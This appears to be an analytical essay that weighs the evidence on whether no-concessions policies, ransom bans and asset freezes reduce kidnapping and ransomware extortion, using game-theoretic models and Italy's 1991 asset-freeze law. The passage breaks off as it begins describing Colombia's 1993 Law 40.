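# Do no-concessions policies and ransom bans reduce kidnapping and extortion?

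## How refusing to pay is supposed to deter, and when it should fail

A no-concessions policy is a government's declared refusal to give anything to people who take hostages or make similar threats. A ransom ban is a law that forbids families, firms or public bodies to pay. Both rest on the idea that kidnappers and extortionists act for gain, so most should stop if the gain disappears. Italy and Colombia passed laws against ransom payments in the early 1990s, and the United States and Britain refuse to pay terrorist groups for hostages. More recently, legislators have turned their attention to ransomware, software that locks or steals data so that criminals can demand payment for its return or secrecy.

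Chatham House's *We do not negotiate with terrorists* (2022) states the usual theory that if nations stay united and never pay, terrorists will stop seeing hostages as a way to raise money or win concessions. It also reports that some experienced negotiators think refusing to engage repeats old mistakes and loses lives needlessly. Evidence could in principle settle these claims, but first it helps to specify what each rule forbids and whom it binds.

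Extortion means demanding something by threatening harm that the threatener would otherwise have no reason to inflict. A kidnapper who wants money, for example, gains nothing from a hostage's death in itself. If a group intends to kill its captives anyway and also asks for money, that is not extortion in this sense, and paying may not save them.

A concession is anything given to a threatener to end the threat. *Four Myths About Ransoms*, an article in favour of paying, lists what a no-concessions policy rules out: ransoms, prisoner releases, troop withdrawals and any other change of policy made to get a hostage back. The list does not include talking, and a government can talk to hostage-takers for weeks without conceding anything. Economists often blur this difference. *Terrorism & game theory* (Sandler and Arce, 2003) calls a refusal to give in a "no-negotiation" policy, and *Calculating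 Terror* (Laster, 2013), a master's thesis on hostage-taking, uses "bargain" to mean granting the demand outright.

A no-concessions policy binds only the government that declares it. The hostage's family or employer can still pay unless another law, such as a ransom ban, stops them. An asset freeze is a court order that blocks the property of a victim and close relatives so that they cannot raise a ransom even if they intend to pay. Italy made such orders mandatory in 1991. Because none of these rules binds the threatener, deterrence depends on credibility, the degree to which threateners believe that the refusal will hold when a life or a business is at stake.

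### Why each victim pays

If a gang demands 100 to unlock files worth 300 to a company, paying saves the company 200, provided the gang keeps its word. But that gang and others also learn from the payment that this kind of attack works. Most of the harm from later attacks falls on companies that have not yet been attacked, so the company deciding whether to pay has little reason to consider it.

*Economic Analysis of Ransomware* (2017) makes the same point from the side of those who refuse. When fewer victims pay, the criminals' maximum profit falls, and so does the ransom that achieves it. Refusing therefore has a positive externality, meaning that it benefits others without rewarding the person who bears the loss. Backing up files has the same effect with much less sacrifice. The paper suggests that social norms against paying may help. *To pay or not* (Cartwright, Hernandez-Castro and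 Cartwright, 2019) goes further and argues that these effects on other victims call for some intervention by governments or other outsiders.

Instead of banning ransom payments, a government could tax them or subsidise refusal until the private cost of paying matches the social cost. *"Extortionality" in Ransomware Attacks* models this for several firms that face attacks over many periods, where each payment raises the risk of later attacks on all of them. If attackers do not adjust their ransom demands in response to the policy, taxes or subsidies can make a complete ban unnecessary. If they do adjust, victims may end up more inclined to pay than before, and a ban may be the only option left.

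Block and Tinsley (2008), cited in *Understanding Ransom Kidnapping and Its Duration* (Detotto, McCannon and Vannini, 2012), also object to ransom bans on principle, arguing that they punish the victim and not the criminal. They grant that such laws may reduce the harm to third parties but still find them hard to justify. A family under a ban gives up its best chance of getting someone back, for the benefit of strangers. Whether that is fair to ask depends a good deal on whether the strangers do benefit.

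### The threatener's arithmetic

A simple formula shows what a refusal has to achieve. Write the threatener's expected gain from one threat as

pR + V − c − qS

where p is the chance that the victim pays, R the ransom, c the cost of mounting the threat, q the chance of capture and S the penalty on capture. V stands for other rewards: whatever the threatener gains even if nobody concedes, such as publicity, hostages to use as shields, or stolen data to sell. The threat is worth making when the total is above zero. What counts is the threatener's own estimate of p, which may be well off the true figure.

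Let R = 100, c = 10 and S = 200. These are invented numbers, chosen to make the sums easy.

| Situation | p | V | q | Expected gain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No ban | 0.8 | 0 | 0.1 | 50 |
| Ban that halves the chance of payment | 0.4 | 0 | 0.1 | 10 |
| Nobody ever pays | 0 | 0 | 0.1 | −30 |
| Nobody ever pays, but there are other rewards | 0 | 40 | 0.1 | 10 |
| No ban, better policing | 0.8 | 0 | 0.4 | −10 |

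When the chance of capture (q) is 0.1 and criminals gain nothing besides the ransom (V = 0), their costs and expected penalties come to 30, so threats are profitable whenever the chance that a victim pays (p) is above 0.3. A ban that cuts p from 0.8 to 0.4 therefore deters nobody, even though half of the victims who would have paid now refuse, and many families or firms suffer the consequences. If V is 40, threats are profitable even if no victim pays. Raising q to 0.4 through better policing, with V at zero, makes threats unprofitable even though four in five victims still pay.

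A ban may deter some threateners and not others, because their costs and expected penalties differ. In this example, a fall in p from 0.8 to 0.4 would deter those whose costs and expected penalties add up to between 40 and 80, but not those with lower totals. The break-even point also depends on the size of the ransom. If a victim can pay 1,000 instead of 100, the threat is worth making at any p above 0.03. A ban that nine in ten victims obey could therefore end threats against people of modest means without protecting the rich.

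The formula treats p and R as given, but in practice the two sides settle them between themselves. The best-known model of how they do so is almost fifty years old.

### Selten's kidnapping game

The German game theorist Reinhard Selten published "A simple game model of kidnapping" in 1976. *Kidnapping model* (Iqbal, Masson and Abbott, 2017) restates it in full before extending it. The game has two players, a kidnapper and the hostage's family. The kidnapper decides whether to take a hostage and, if so, demands a ransom D. The family offers an amount C, from zero up to D. The kidnapper then either accepts the offer and frees the hostage or kills the hostage. Afterwards, the police catch the kidnapper with probability q.

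| Outcome | Kidnapper gets | Family gets |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No kidnapping | 0 | 0 |
| Hostage freed, kidnapper escapes | C | −C |
| Hostage freed, police catch kidnapper | −X | 0 |
| Hostage killed, kidnapper escapes | −Y | −W |
| Hostage killed, police catch kidnapper | −Z | −W |

All the letters are positive amounts, and Z is at least as large as X because the penalty for murder is no lighter than the penalty for kidnapping. W is the family's loss if the hostage dies. If the police catch the kidnapper after a release, they return the ransom, so the family's payoff is zero.

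Solving such a game starts from the last move. Once the family has made its offer, killing the hostage brings the kidnapper only losses, so a calculating kidnapper always lets the hostage go. That makes the threat empty, and the family has no reason to pay anything. Selten therefore assumed that kidnappers do not always calculate. In his model, the kidnapper reacts to a low offer by killing the hostage in anger with probability a(1 − C/D), where C is the offer and D is the demand. The constant a lies between 0 and 1 and measures how dangerous it is to haggle. The risk falls from a when the family offers nothing to zero when it offers the full demand.

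The family now weighs money against that risk. It pays the demand D in full if D is at most [a/(1 + a)] × W/(1 − q). Above that point, it offers less as D rises, and nothing once D exceeds [a/(1 − a)] × W/(1 − q). The kidnapper's best demand is the largest sum the family will pay in full. In equilibrium, the family pays, the hostage comes home, and the kidnapper's expected gain is aW/(1 + a) − qX. The kidnapping takes place if that gain is positive.

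Suppose, for example, that a = 0.5, W = 300, X = 200 and q = 0.1. The kidnapper demands 111, receives it and has an expected gain of 80. If the kidnapper demanded 200 instead, the family would offer about 67, and the hostage would die with probability one third. If the chance of capture increases to 0.4, the expected gain drops to 20, but the demand goes up to 167. Iqbal and colleagues explain that the demand rises because a family more likely to get its money back is willing to pay more.

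The restated game contains no law against paying, but one is easy to add. Suppose an asset freeze limits what the family can raise to some amount B, below the 111 it would otherwise have paid, and the kidnapper knows this. The kidnapper's best demand is then B, and the expected gain is (1 − q)B − qX. With q back at 0.1, the gain stays positive until B falls to about 22. A freeze that halves what families can raise therefore roughly halves the ransom but prevents no kidnappings by kidnappers like this one.

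The hostage is more likely to die if the kidnapper does not believe in the limit. A kidnapper who thinks the family has money hidden abroad will still ask for 111. The family offers the 22 it has, and the hostage dies with probability 0.4. In this model, a law that kidnappers don't believe in is more dangerous for hostages than no law or one that kidnappers believe. The early period of any new ban, before kidnappers have learned whether it binds, ought to be the most dangerous.

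Cartwright and colleagues apply the game to ransomware, where W becomes the victim's loss if the files are never recovered. A victim with a recent backup has a W close to zero, which lowers the ransom. They also note that the victim's perception of a is what matters, so criminals have a reason to look volatile.

The family in Selten's model plays only once, and nothing it does changes the odds for the next family, so it has no reason to refuse to pay for the next family's sake. A government differs because it will face hostage-takers again.

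### Lapan and Sandler on the pledge never to concede

Lapan and Sandler (1988), in *To Bargain or Not To Bargain*, asked when a government would want to commit in advance to refusing concessions. Sandler and Arce describe the 1988 model as a game. The government first decides how much to spend on protection, which sets the chance that an attempt to seize hostages fails. The terrorists consider that chance and the chance that the government will give in, and they attack if they expect a net gain. The game can end in four ways: no attack, a failed attack, a successful seizure followed by concessions, or a successful seizure followed by refusal.

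In symbols, let θ be the chance that the raid fails and p the chance that the government concedes once it has failed to prevent a seizure. Let F, M and N be the terrorists' payoffs from a failed raid, a concession and a refusal. They attack when

θF + (1 − θ)[pM + (1 − p)N] > 0.

If everyone believes a pledge to refuse, p is zero and M drops out of the sum, leaving θF + (1 − θ)N. The pledge deters only if that remainder is not positive. Sandler and Arce report that, in Lapan and Sandler's analysis, the pledge works if terrorists believe it, information is complete, terrorists gain only from concessions, and the government spends enough on protection to keep raids from succeeding. Sandler and Arce call every one of these conditions suspect in practice.

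A no-concessions pledge can deter hostage-takers only if they believe it, but a government makes the pledge before it knows who the hostages will be. If the captives matter enough, giving in will look better than holding out, and the government will want to break its word. Economists call such a policy time-inconsistent. Sandler and Arce give two examples from governments that were firm in public. In May 1974 Israel was ready to trade prisoners for schoolchildren seized at Maalot, and in 1985 and 1986 the Reagan administration supplied arms in exchange for the release of Benjamin Weir, Lawrence Jenco and David Jacobsen. *Children Held Hostage*, a commentary in the Los Angeles Times, argued that the secret arms sales seriously damaged American credibility because the United States had so often said it would never concede. Mikhail Gorbachev had announced no policy, so he could deal with a gang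 of hostage-takers as he saw fit without breaking his word. The commentary suggested that the United States consider having no declared policy either.

The other remedy is to make the promise harder to break. Sandler and Arce mention a constitutional amendment or a costly punishment for officials who give in. A mandatory asset freeze works similarly, since it leaves less for anyone to decide while a hostage's life is in danger. Concern for its reputation may also lead a government to keep its promise, a possibility Lapan and Sandler examined in a multi-period version of the game. Laster says their treatment lacks a detailed analysis of repeated play, and considers the whole literature too undeveloped to support policy recommendations.

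Neither side has complete information. The government cannot know how damaging refusal will be until it learns who has been taken, and terrorists cannot be sure how much pressure a particular cabinet will withstand. This uncertainty is largely what makes the pledge hard to believe. If terrorists knew that a government would always find refusing less damaging than conceding, they would hardly need a pledge to convince them.

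**Attackers gain only from concessions.** This condition fails for any group that values attention. In the formula, F or N is then positive, and a fanatical group may attack a government it fully expects to refuse, because even a failed mission advertises the cause or makes martyrs. Mohr and Schmidt-Mohr (1997), in *On the Rationality of Kidnaps, Blackguards, and Hostages*, also conclude from this literature that committing not to concede is no cure-all.

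Laster models this difference with two types of hostage-taker. "Kidnappers" take hostages only if they believe the government will give in. "Killers" take hostages regardless and kill them even if the government meets every demand. Refusing to pay does not deter killers, but it also causes no additional deaths, since paying would not have saved anyone. Refusal can deter kidnappers, but when it fails to, a hostage may die whom payment would have saved. A government facing its first demand from an unfamiliar group does not know which type it is dealing with.

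One condition for deterrence is **enough protection to stop every raid**. Laster objects that countries that refuse concessions and spend vast sums on security still suffer attacks. The condition is also odd, because if no raid ever succeeded, there would be no hostages and the pledge would never come into play. And if terrorists gained only from concessions and believed they would get none, the effort and expense of mounting a raid would deter them even without guards. Protection seems more like a substitute for the other conditions, useful to the extent that they fail.

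Ordinary criminals come closer to meeting these conditions than terrorists do. A gang that kidnaps for money has little use for publicity, so V should be near zero, but it is unclear whether families will obey a ban. A government dealing with terrorists may well obey its own rule, but it is unclear whether V is low enough. A ban that worked against bandits would therefore be weak evidence for refusing to pay terrorists, and vice versa.

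### What a researcher can measure

"Does it work?" covers at least five separate outcomes, and a policy can improve one while it worsens another.

The most obvious measure of deterrence is the number of threats. To judge whether a policy changed that number, a researcher has to estimate what would have happened without the policy, which is hard when the events are rare. The count may also be unreliable, because a family that plans to pay illegally has a good reason not to call the police.

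Refusing to pay may also change **who is targeted**. A fall in attacks in one place may be displacement, meaning that threats have shifted to other victims, places or methods. Sandler and Arce note that terrorists turned from hijacking aircraft to kidnapping when airports installed metal detectors in January 1973. They also describe models in which each country's protective spending pushes attacks on to its neighbours. A refusal by one government could do the same, so a study confined to that country may overstate the policy's benefit by missing attacks that moved elsewhere.

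The **size of payments** is hard to interpret because it can rise even when a policy is working. In Selten's game, an effective freeze lowers the ransom, but better policing raises it while making kidnapping less attractive.

In theory, stopping families from paying could lengthen or shorten captivity. Detotto and colleagues model a kidnapper who decides each day whether to take the family's current offer or wait for a better one, at the risk of arrest, escape or the hostage's death. A low first offer lengthens captivity, while slow growth in the offers shortens it because the kidnapper has less to gain by waiting. A law that keeps families from raising money should both lower the first offer and slow the growth. In their records of Sardinian kidnappings from 1960 to 2010, policies meant to stop families from paying were associated with significantly shorter captivities. But the 134 cases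 they analysed include only victims who survived, leaving out 28 who died in the same period. If a policy shortened some captivities by getting hostages killed, the data would miss those cases.

A ban that reduces kidnappings can still increase **deaths**. Vannini, Detotto and McCannon (2015), in *Ransom Kidnapping*, conclude that limiting a family's ability to pay makes kidnapping less frequent but may have unintended effects on fatalities and on the length of captivity. In Selten's game, for example, suppose that before a ban there are 100 kidnappings a year, every family pays in full and every hostage comes home. After the ban there are 40, no family can pay anything, and the kidnappers, who had not expected this, kill with probability 0.5. Kidnappings have fallen by 60 per cent, but deaths have risen from zero to 20 a year.

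## Italy's 1991 law freezing the assets of kidnap victims' families

Kidnapping for ransom was a large criminal business in Italy from the late 1960s to the mid-1990s. Barbieri and Mete (2021), in *Kidnappings by the ’Ndrangheta*, counted 688 cases between 1968 and 2012 and sorted 654 of them by type of gang. They attribute 448 to the ’Ndrangheta, the mafia of Calabria in southern Italy. It took most of its victims outside Calabria and hid many of them in the region's Aspromonte mountains. Sardinian gangs carried out 133. Of the 654 hostages, kidnappers released 440, police or others freed 94, 41 escaped, and 79 died.

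In 1991 the Italian government tried to stop ransom payments by requiring judges to freeze the property of victims' families. Magistrates already had the power to do this but could choose whether to use it. One magistrate froze a family's property in a case that helped bring about the law.

### The Casella kidnapping

In January 1988 kidnappers seized Cesare Casella in Pavia, near Milan, and took him to the Aspromonte. They first demanded eight billion lire, worth about eight million euros in 2021, but came down to one billion, which the family paid that August. The kidnappers then told the family to treat this as a first instalment and demanded another two billion. Their demand had risen to five billion by June 1989, then fell back to one billion.

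After the first payment, Vincenzo Calia, a young magistrate in Pavia, froze the relatives' bank accounts. Barbieri and Mete write that such freezes often destroyed a family's trust in the magistrate, so families looked for other ways to pay. Other parts of the state could meanwhile be working towards a payment. Here the NOCS, a police special unit, advised paying the second instalment because it thought the kidnappers controlled the Aspromonte too firmly for an armed operation. Calia then asked the GIS, a special unit of the Carabinieri (Italy's military police), which thought an operation could work.

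On Christmas Eve 1989 the GIS sent an armoured copy of the agreed car to the meeting point, with one officer in the driver's seat and another in the boot. They wounded and captured one of the kidnappers, Giuseppe Strangio. Police who didn't know about the operation heard the shots and ran to the scene, which endangered the plain-clothes Carabinieri and ruined their plan to use Strangio to free Casella at once. But Strangio agreed to send messages from prison to keep Casella alive. On 30 January 1990, after 743 days in captivity, Casella got loose from his stake and reached a nearby house.

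The effect of the freeze is unclear. It came too late to prevent the first payment, and the kidnappers apparently demanded five billion lire after it was imposed. They may not have believed that the family had run out of money, which is the dangerous case in Selten's model. Barbieri and Mete, who wrote their account with Calia's help, suspect but cannot document that the Interior Ministry was pursuing its own plan.

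### What the law required

The government issued the rules as an emergency decree on 15 January 1991, and parliament converted it into Law 82 on 15 March. Under the Corte Suprema di Cassazione's *Decreto Legge 15 gennaio 1991 n. 8* (1991), the consolidated text on the website of Italy's highest appeal court, the prosecutor in any case of kidnapping for ransom must request a freeze and the judge must order it. The freeze covers everything belonging to the victim, the victim's spouse, and any relatives or in-laws who live with them. The judge may also freeze other people's property, including that of relatives who live elsewhere, if there is good reason to think it could go towards the ransom.

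A freeze lasts up to a year, and the judge can renew it. The family can still run its business and live in its house, and the judge can release money for family or business needs.

The decree also tried to cut off money from outside the family. Anyone who helps get a ransom to kidnappers commits a crime, and any contract made for that purpose is void. An Italian citizen who insures against paying a ransom for a kidnapping in Italy, even with a company abroad, faces one to three years in prison. People who know about a kidnapping or a ransom demand and don't tell the authorities face up to three years.

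Close relatives are exempt from punishment for paying and for keeping quiet. A father who raises the money despite the freeze can hand it over without committing a crime, but a friend who helps him may go to prison. The law therefore combines an asset freeze on the household with a ransom ban on everyone else.

The law also permits one kind of ransom, a "controlled payment" that a judge can authorise if it is needed to gather evidence or to identify or catch the kidnappers. The law does not list saving the hostage's life as a reason to allow payment.

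Kidnappings did not drop suddenly in 1991. Even if they had, that would not have proved that the freeze worked, because the decree also provided for joint investigation teams from Italy's three police forces.

### When kidnapping fell

Barbieri and Mete count 511 kidnappings from 1974 to 1984, about 46 a year, and 102 from 1985 to 1994, about 10 a year. A 1998 report by parliament's Antimafia Commission, partly republished by Mazzenzana (2017) in *Relazione sui sequestri di persona a scopo di estorsione*, gives Interior Ministry figures for each year. These are slightly higher because they count victims rather than incidents.

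| Period | Victims | Victims per year |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1974–78 | 268 | 54 |
| 1979–84 | 262 | 44 |
| 1985–90 | 72 | 12 |
| 1991–93 | 28 | 9 |
| 1994–97 | 12 | 3 |

The number of victims peaked at 75 in 1977 and had fallen to 7 by 1990. It rose to 12 in 1991, the first year of the law, then was 7 in 1992 and 9 in 1993. From 1994 it never exceeded 5.

Most of the fall therefore came before the law. The later fall, from 12 victims a year to 3, was about as steep in proportion as the earlier one from 44 to 12, which could be evidence that the freeze helped. But estimates of how many kidnappings there would have been without the law depend heavily on the years used. A constant percentage decline fitted to the years 1986 to 1990 predicts about 24 victims in total for 1991 to 1997. If the fit also includes 1985, when there were only 9, the prediction is about 46. The actual number was 40,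 which would suggest that the law increased kidnapping by the first estimate and slightly reduced it by the second, so the national totals cannot show whether the law worked.

The later figures may also be less complete. Barbieri and Mete say that families reported almost all kidnappings, unlike the demands for protection money in Palermo described in a later section. But after 1991, reporting a kidnapping to the police led straight to a freeze, which gave families a reason to keep quiet. A long kidnapping is hard to hide, but a family could easily conceal one that lasted two days.

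Barbieri and Mete found no marked change over time in the share of hostages who died, apart from a brief spike in 1989. Selten's model suggests that the first years of a ban should be the most dangerous for hostages, but the national figures do not show this pattern. But with only about ten victims a year, a real increase would be easy to miss.

### Other explanations for the fall

Some kidnapping groups had stopped well before 1991. The Sicilian Mafia's ruling commission banned kidnapping in Sicily because it feared losing local support and attracting police. Sicilian gangs who worked further north soon put their ransom money into drugs. In the north-east, gangs of travelling fairground workers carried out many kidnappings between 1975 and 1983 but stopped after courts convicted the main organisers. In Sardinia, gangs expanded in the late 1970s by recruiting people they knew less well, and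 a few informers then exposed them.

The ’Ndrangheta kept kidnapping for longer. Roberto Pennisi, an anti-mafia prosecutor in Reggio Calabria, told the Antimafia Commission that it stopped in 1991 because it had gained a world monopoly on cocaine. In Mazzenzana's extracts, he says that a month of cocaine trafficking earned far more than kidnapping, took fewer people and attracted less attention. He surely exaggerated the monopoly when he claimed that every gram in the world passed through Calabrian hands, but his reasoning holds without it. A gang that can earn more elsewhere gives up those earnings while its people guard a hostage, which raises the cost of a kidnapping in the expected-gain formula even if the ransom stays the same.

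The Commission also mentions that the clans of Reggio Calabria made peace in 1991, ending a war that had begun in 1985. They set up a joint leadership that wanted to do business quietly, but kidnappings brought large numbers of police into the Aspromonte.

Barbieri and Mete think the drug trade explains only a limited part of the decline and put more weight on politics and policing. By the 1980s a small number of families around Locri, on the Calabrian coast, did most of the kidnapping, so investigators knew whom to watch. In January 1990, near Luino in Lombardy, Carabinieri shot dead four men who were about to carry out a kidnapping. New prison rules denied privileges to convicted kidnappers who did not cooperate with investigators. Still, police had freed the hostage in only 12 per cent of 176 cases between 1971 and 1996, and just 41 per cent of cases had ended in a final conviction, according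 to *Nuove norme in materia di sequestro di persona a scopo di estorsione*, a Senate bill to amend the 1991 law (Nieddu, Salvi and colleagues, 1998).

Barbieri and Mete attribute the tougher measures to electoral pressure. Casella's mother, Angela Montagna, appeared in chains in the main square of Locri, and the photograph spread around the world. In June 1989 the mayors of 42 Calabrian towns resigned together in protest at the government's failure to defeat the mafia. The Christian Democrats, who led the government, also feared losing northern votes to the Lombard League, which campaigned against the south and the central state. Kidnapping thus became a political emergency when it was already much rarer than ten years earlier.

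In their view the law "in itself explains little". Kidnappings had been falling for years before it came in and still occurred afterwards, and the law could not stop families from trying everything to save a relative. They also doubt that it immediately changed how the state behaved, and suggest that officials kept using secret contacts with the kidnappers and ended them only when the ’Ndrangheta was already pulling out of kidnapping.

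Their case against the law as the cause of the decline is stronger than their case for politics. They do not measure electoral pressure or compare it with the yearly figures, and because that pressure produced both the law and the crackdown, it is hard to treat the law and politics as rival explanations. The pressure also came too late to explain the steepest drop, from 42 victims in 1983 to 9 in 1985, four years before the photograph in Locri. The convictions of the fairground gangs may account for some of that drop, but no one has fully explained it.

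### The case for the law

Nieddu and 16 other senators wrote in 1998 that the law had worked and that it deterred kidnappers. Both the number of kidnappings and the size of ransoms had fallen. The senators accepted that the hard line did not account for the whole decline but thought it had reinforced it. The freeze also helped families bargain, since they could point to it when kidnappers asked for more.

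The senators acknowledged that the law prolonged hostages' captivity, because families needed time to find a way round it, but they thought the delay hurt the kidnappers too. They said that after about six months gangs tended to quarrel and make mistakes that helped investigators identify them, so a slow kidnapping was a poor investment. If the senators were right, the law deterred kidnappers partly by prolonging the suffering of people already taken hostage.

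The Antimafia Commission was more cautious, noting that the ’Ndrangheta gave up kidnapping in the year the law passed and calling a connection possible. But Calabria had six more kidnappings in 1992 and 1993, which the Commission blamed on criminals outside the ’Ndrangheta who took people without much money. Pennisi thought these criminals expected someone else to pay if the family could not. Newspapers had widely reported that parts of the state had paid earlier ransoms.

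According to Mazzenzana's extracts, the Commission concluded that kidnapping in Calabria ended because the belief that the government would pay turned out to be wrong, since only the victims' relatives paid in those years. That is a fairly good argument for refusing to pay, but a weaker one for freezing assets. By the Commission's own account, relatives were still paying, and the hope of government money had kept the crime going. A freeze can convince kidnappers that a family is poor, but it doesn't remove their hope that the state will pay.

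### Longer or shorter captivity

Critics of the law emphasised the longer captivity that its supporters conceded. In another Senate bill, *Modifica alle misure in materia di sequestri di persona*, Campus, Caruso and colleagues (1996) cited a newspaper interview in which Sardinia's former anti-mafia prosecutor called the freeze absurd and uncivilised and blamed it for a hostage's death. They claimed that the law's only real effects in Sardinia were to delay releases, add to families' distress and turn families against the authorities, making kidnappers harder to catch.

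In their 2012 working paper, Detotto and colleagues used their Sardinian records to test the law's effect on the length of captivity. The 134 surviving hostages were held for 57 days on average and 325 days at most. Families paid a ransom in three quarters of the cases.

The paper uses a survival model, which estimates the chance that captivity ends on a given day if it has not ended already. The model compares these chances through hazard ratios. A ratio of 2 means captivity is twice as likely to end on any given day, so it tends to be shorter, and a ratio below 1 means it tends to be longer. Victims from the families of managers and entrepreneurs had a ratio of 0.44 compared with those from the families of independent professionals such as doctors. Detotto and colleagues had expected this, because a family whose wealth is in a business needs time to turn it into cash. A freeze, as the previous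 section explained, could in theory either lengthen or shorten captivity.

In the main model, the hazard ratio for the law is 1.11, which is not significantly different from 1. The margin of error runs from about 0.5 to 2.4, so the law could have done anything from halving the daily chance that captivity ended to more than doubling it.

When Detotto and colleagues add a time trend, the ratio rises to 3.07 and becomes statistically significant. Captivity in Sardinia had been getting longer for decades, and in this model the daily chance that it ended fell by about 6 per cent a year. If that trend would have continued after 1991, hostages taken under the law got out much sooner than they otherwise would have. But a ratio of 3.07 offsets only about 18 years of the trend, and if captivity would have stopped getting longer without the law, the law may have had no effect. The previous section's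 finding that policies against paying were associated with shorter captivity depends on the assumption that the trend would have continued.

Barbieri and Mete report that captivity lasted an average of 49 days in the 1970s, 99 in the 1980s and 74 in the 1990s. The average fell in the decade of the law, but the number of kidnappings also fell and the mix of gangs changed, so the national figures do not establish whether the law affected how long victims were held.

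Only about 17 of the 134 Sardinian cases came after the law. Some lasted a few days and others around 200. Detotto and colleagues suggest that the law caused this split, because some kidnappers switched to "express" kidnappings (four days or less) to take what they could before a judge could freeze the family's assets, while others had to wait longer for the family to raise money in secret.

This is plausible, but the paper's test of it is too unreliable to help. The paper estimates the law's effect on the chance of an express kidnapping at 6.54 × 10⁻⁴⁸, effectively zero, with a standard error about 70 times as large, yet it marks the result as highly significant. Numbers like these usually mean that the model had too few cases to separate the effects of its variables.

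The paper also assumes, without testing, that restricting families' ability to pay deters kidnapping. Its raw counts for Sardinia give the law some support. They show roughly 47 cases in the 1970s, 38 in the 1980s, 16 in the 1990s and 3 in the 2000s, so the steepest falls came in the last two decades, when the law applied, unlike in the country as a whole. But these counts leave out hostages who died, and the paper mentions better enforcement and economic growth as likely reasons for the decline. The 2015 article *Ransom Kidnapping*, by the same three economists, does conclude that limits on paying made kidnapping less frequent. The statistical work is therefore somewhat more favourable to the law than Barbieri and Mete's history is.

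### Prison terms and the killing of hostages

Harsher sentences, another rival explanation, carried a risk for hostages. Detotto, McCannon and Vannini studied kidnappings across Italy from 1960 to 2012 in *Evidence of marginal deterrence* (2015). They found that hostage deaths became more common after the state increased the penalty for kidnapping. The death rate fell after the state later increased the penalty for killing a hostage.

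Marginal deterrence is the extra punishment for making a crime worse. If kidnapping carries 10 years and murder 30, a kidnapper who kills the hostage risks another 20. If the sentence for kidnapping rises to 28 years, killing the hostage adds only two and removes a witness. Nieddu and colleagues used the same argument in 1998 against people who wanted life imprisonment for kidnappers. They wrote that hostages were the most dangerous witnesses because during months of captivity they noticed sounds and smells and sometimes recognised their guards.

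These findings are about prison terms, but they matter for judging the freeze because a change in deaths after a ransom ban may be due to a change in sentencing.

### Paying despite the freeze

Families still had ways to pay despite the freeze. Detotto and colleagues cite accounts of some who did not report the kidnapping and others who had a friend or business acquaintance collect the money. Campus and colleagues warned that families might also turn to loan sharks. They said that because the law punished outsiders who helped, relatives had to negotiate in secret or through people with criminal connections, who would tell investigators nothing. Nieddu and colleagues replied that shady professional intermediaries had taken over negotiations before 1991 and that the law was an attempt to stop them.

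Barbieri and Mete write that before 1991 state officials used secret funds to pay informers and intermediaries for the release of hostages, and that the law was partly meant to end this. They think it highly likely that ransoms continued afterwards, and say there was more evidence of payments in the 1990s than before, perhaps because secret transfers had become harder to hide from the press. This seems to conflict with the Commission's statement that only relatives paid in Calabria in the early 1990s. Secret funds leave no public records, so the disagreement would be difficult to resolve now.

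The best-known kidnapping under the law began on 17 June 1997, when three armed men took Giuseppe Soffiantini, a wealthy businessman with a heart condition, from his home in Manerbio, near Brescia. The kidnappers first asked for 20 billion lire and soon halved the demand. Police intercepted their letters, and prosecutors opened negotiations by having police place the newspaper advertisement the kidnappers had asked for.

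The prosecutors wanted to stage a payment and catch at least one of the kidnappers. In September police first tried a route the kidnappers had set, but failed to make contact. On 6 October officers posing as the family's messengers found the kidnappers' signal beside a road east of Rome. They decided that a direct meeting was impossible and left a note asking for Soffiantini's release at the moment of payment. When police tried again on the night of 17 October, the kidnappers opened fire and killed a police inspector, Samuele Donatoni.

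Soffiantini later told the Antimafia Commission, in testimony extracted by Mazzenzana, that his captors became truly vicious whenever police arrived instead of money. They also told him that his sons would rather have him back in pieces than pay. The kidnappers cut off part of both his ears and released him in February 1998, after 237 days. According to *Hostage freed*, a short Reuters report in The Independent, they had collected five billion lire, half of what they were demanding, despite the law.

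The state may have approved the ransom itself. In 1998 the Brescia prosecutors formally requested the release of money for a controlled payment, which the law allows. If the five billion lire came from that request, the family did not evade the freeze. Either way, other kidnappers could see that a gang had mutilated a hostage, killed a policeman and still received five billion lire. In September 1998 a member of the lower house of parliament accused the state of freezing families' assets while secretly bargaining with criminals, citing the Soffiantini case and two others.

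### The law after Soffiantini

Senators began trying to change the law before Soffiantini's release. Campus and colleagues wanted judges to decide case by case, as they had before 1991. Four days after Donatoni was shot, Martelli (1997), in *Abrogazione dell’articolo 1 del decreto-legge 15 gennaio 1991, n. 8*, proposed abolishing the freeze altogether, arguing that a rule against paying would never defeat kidnappers and only made it harder for hostages to get home.

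Nieddu and colleagues wanted to keep the freeze but let families ask a judge for permission to pay when the hostage's life was in danger. Their bill ruled out permission if the kidnappers had injured the hostage. This would give kidnappers a reason not to cut off a hostage's ear, for example, because they would lose the chance of a legal ransom. It would also leave the families of injured hostages with no legal way to pay. Carboni, Bonito and colleagues proposed new rules to the lower house in *Nuove norme in materia di sequestro di persona a scopo di estorsione* (2001) and said that kidnapping was far from defeated.

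None of these proposals had changed the main rules by February 2009. The text of the law that the Corte Suprema di Cassazione had online that month still made the freeze compulsory and allowed controlled payments only to help an investigation.

By then judges had few occasions to use it. Barbieri and Mete's totals imply only about one kidnapping a year between 1995 and 2012. Some cases still prosecuted under the same offence are also very different from the kidnappings of the 1970s and 1980s. Blitz Quotidiano, an Italian news site, reported on one in which the kidnappers held someone for a few hours to collect a drug debt. The Constitutional Court ruled that judges must be able to reduce the sentence for minor cases, because parliament had written the exceptionally harsh penalties for the earlier kidnappings. A freeze is of little use when a kidnapping lasts only a few hours, because it may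 end before a judge can sign the order.

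## Colombia's 1993 ban on ransom payments, and Nigeria's attempt in 2022

Colombia banned ransom payments two years after Italy and went further. Italian law did not punish close relatives who managed to pay despite the freeze, but the rules against paying in the Congreso de Colombia's *Ley 40 de 1993* (1993), or Law 40, made no exception for relatives. The law came into force on 20 January 1993, and on 24 November the Constitutional Court struck down some of those rules and limited others, so the full ban lasted just over ten months.

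Colombia's 1993 law against kidnapping began as a petition signed by more than a million people, and it was the first law to begin that way under the country's 1991 constitution. The Colombian Defence Ministry counted 1,717 kidnappings in 1991, nearly five a day, whereas Italy had 75 victims in its worst year.

### What Law 40 prohibited

The Constitutional Court read article 12 of the 1993 law and related rules as making ransom payment a crime, although no article explicitly made it one. Article 12 set a prison term of one to two years for anyone who took part in negotiating a ransom, acted as a go-between or helped to arrange ransom insurance. Under article 7, anyone who knowingly took part in a transaction meant to raise ransom money faced one to five years. A neighbour who bought a family's farm, knowing what the money was for, could therefore get a longer sentence than the person who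 negotiated with the kidnappers.

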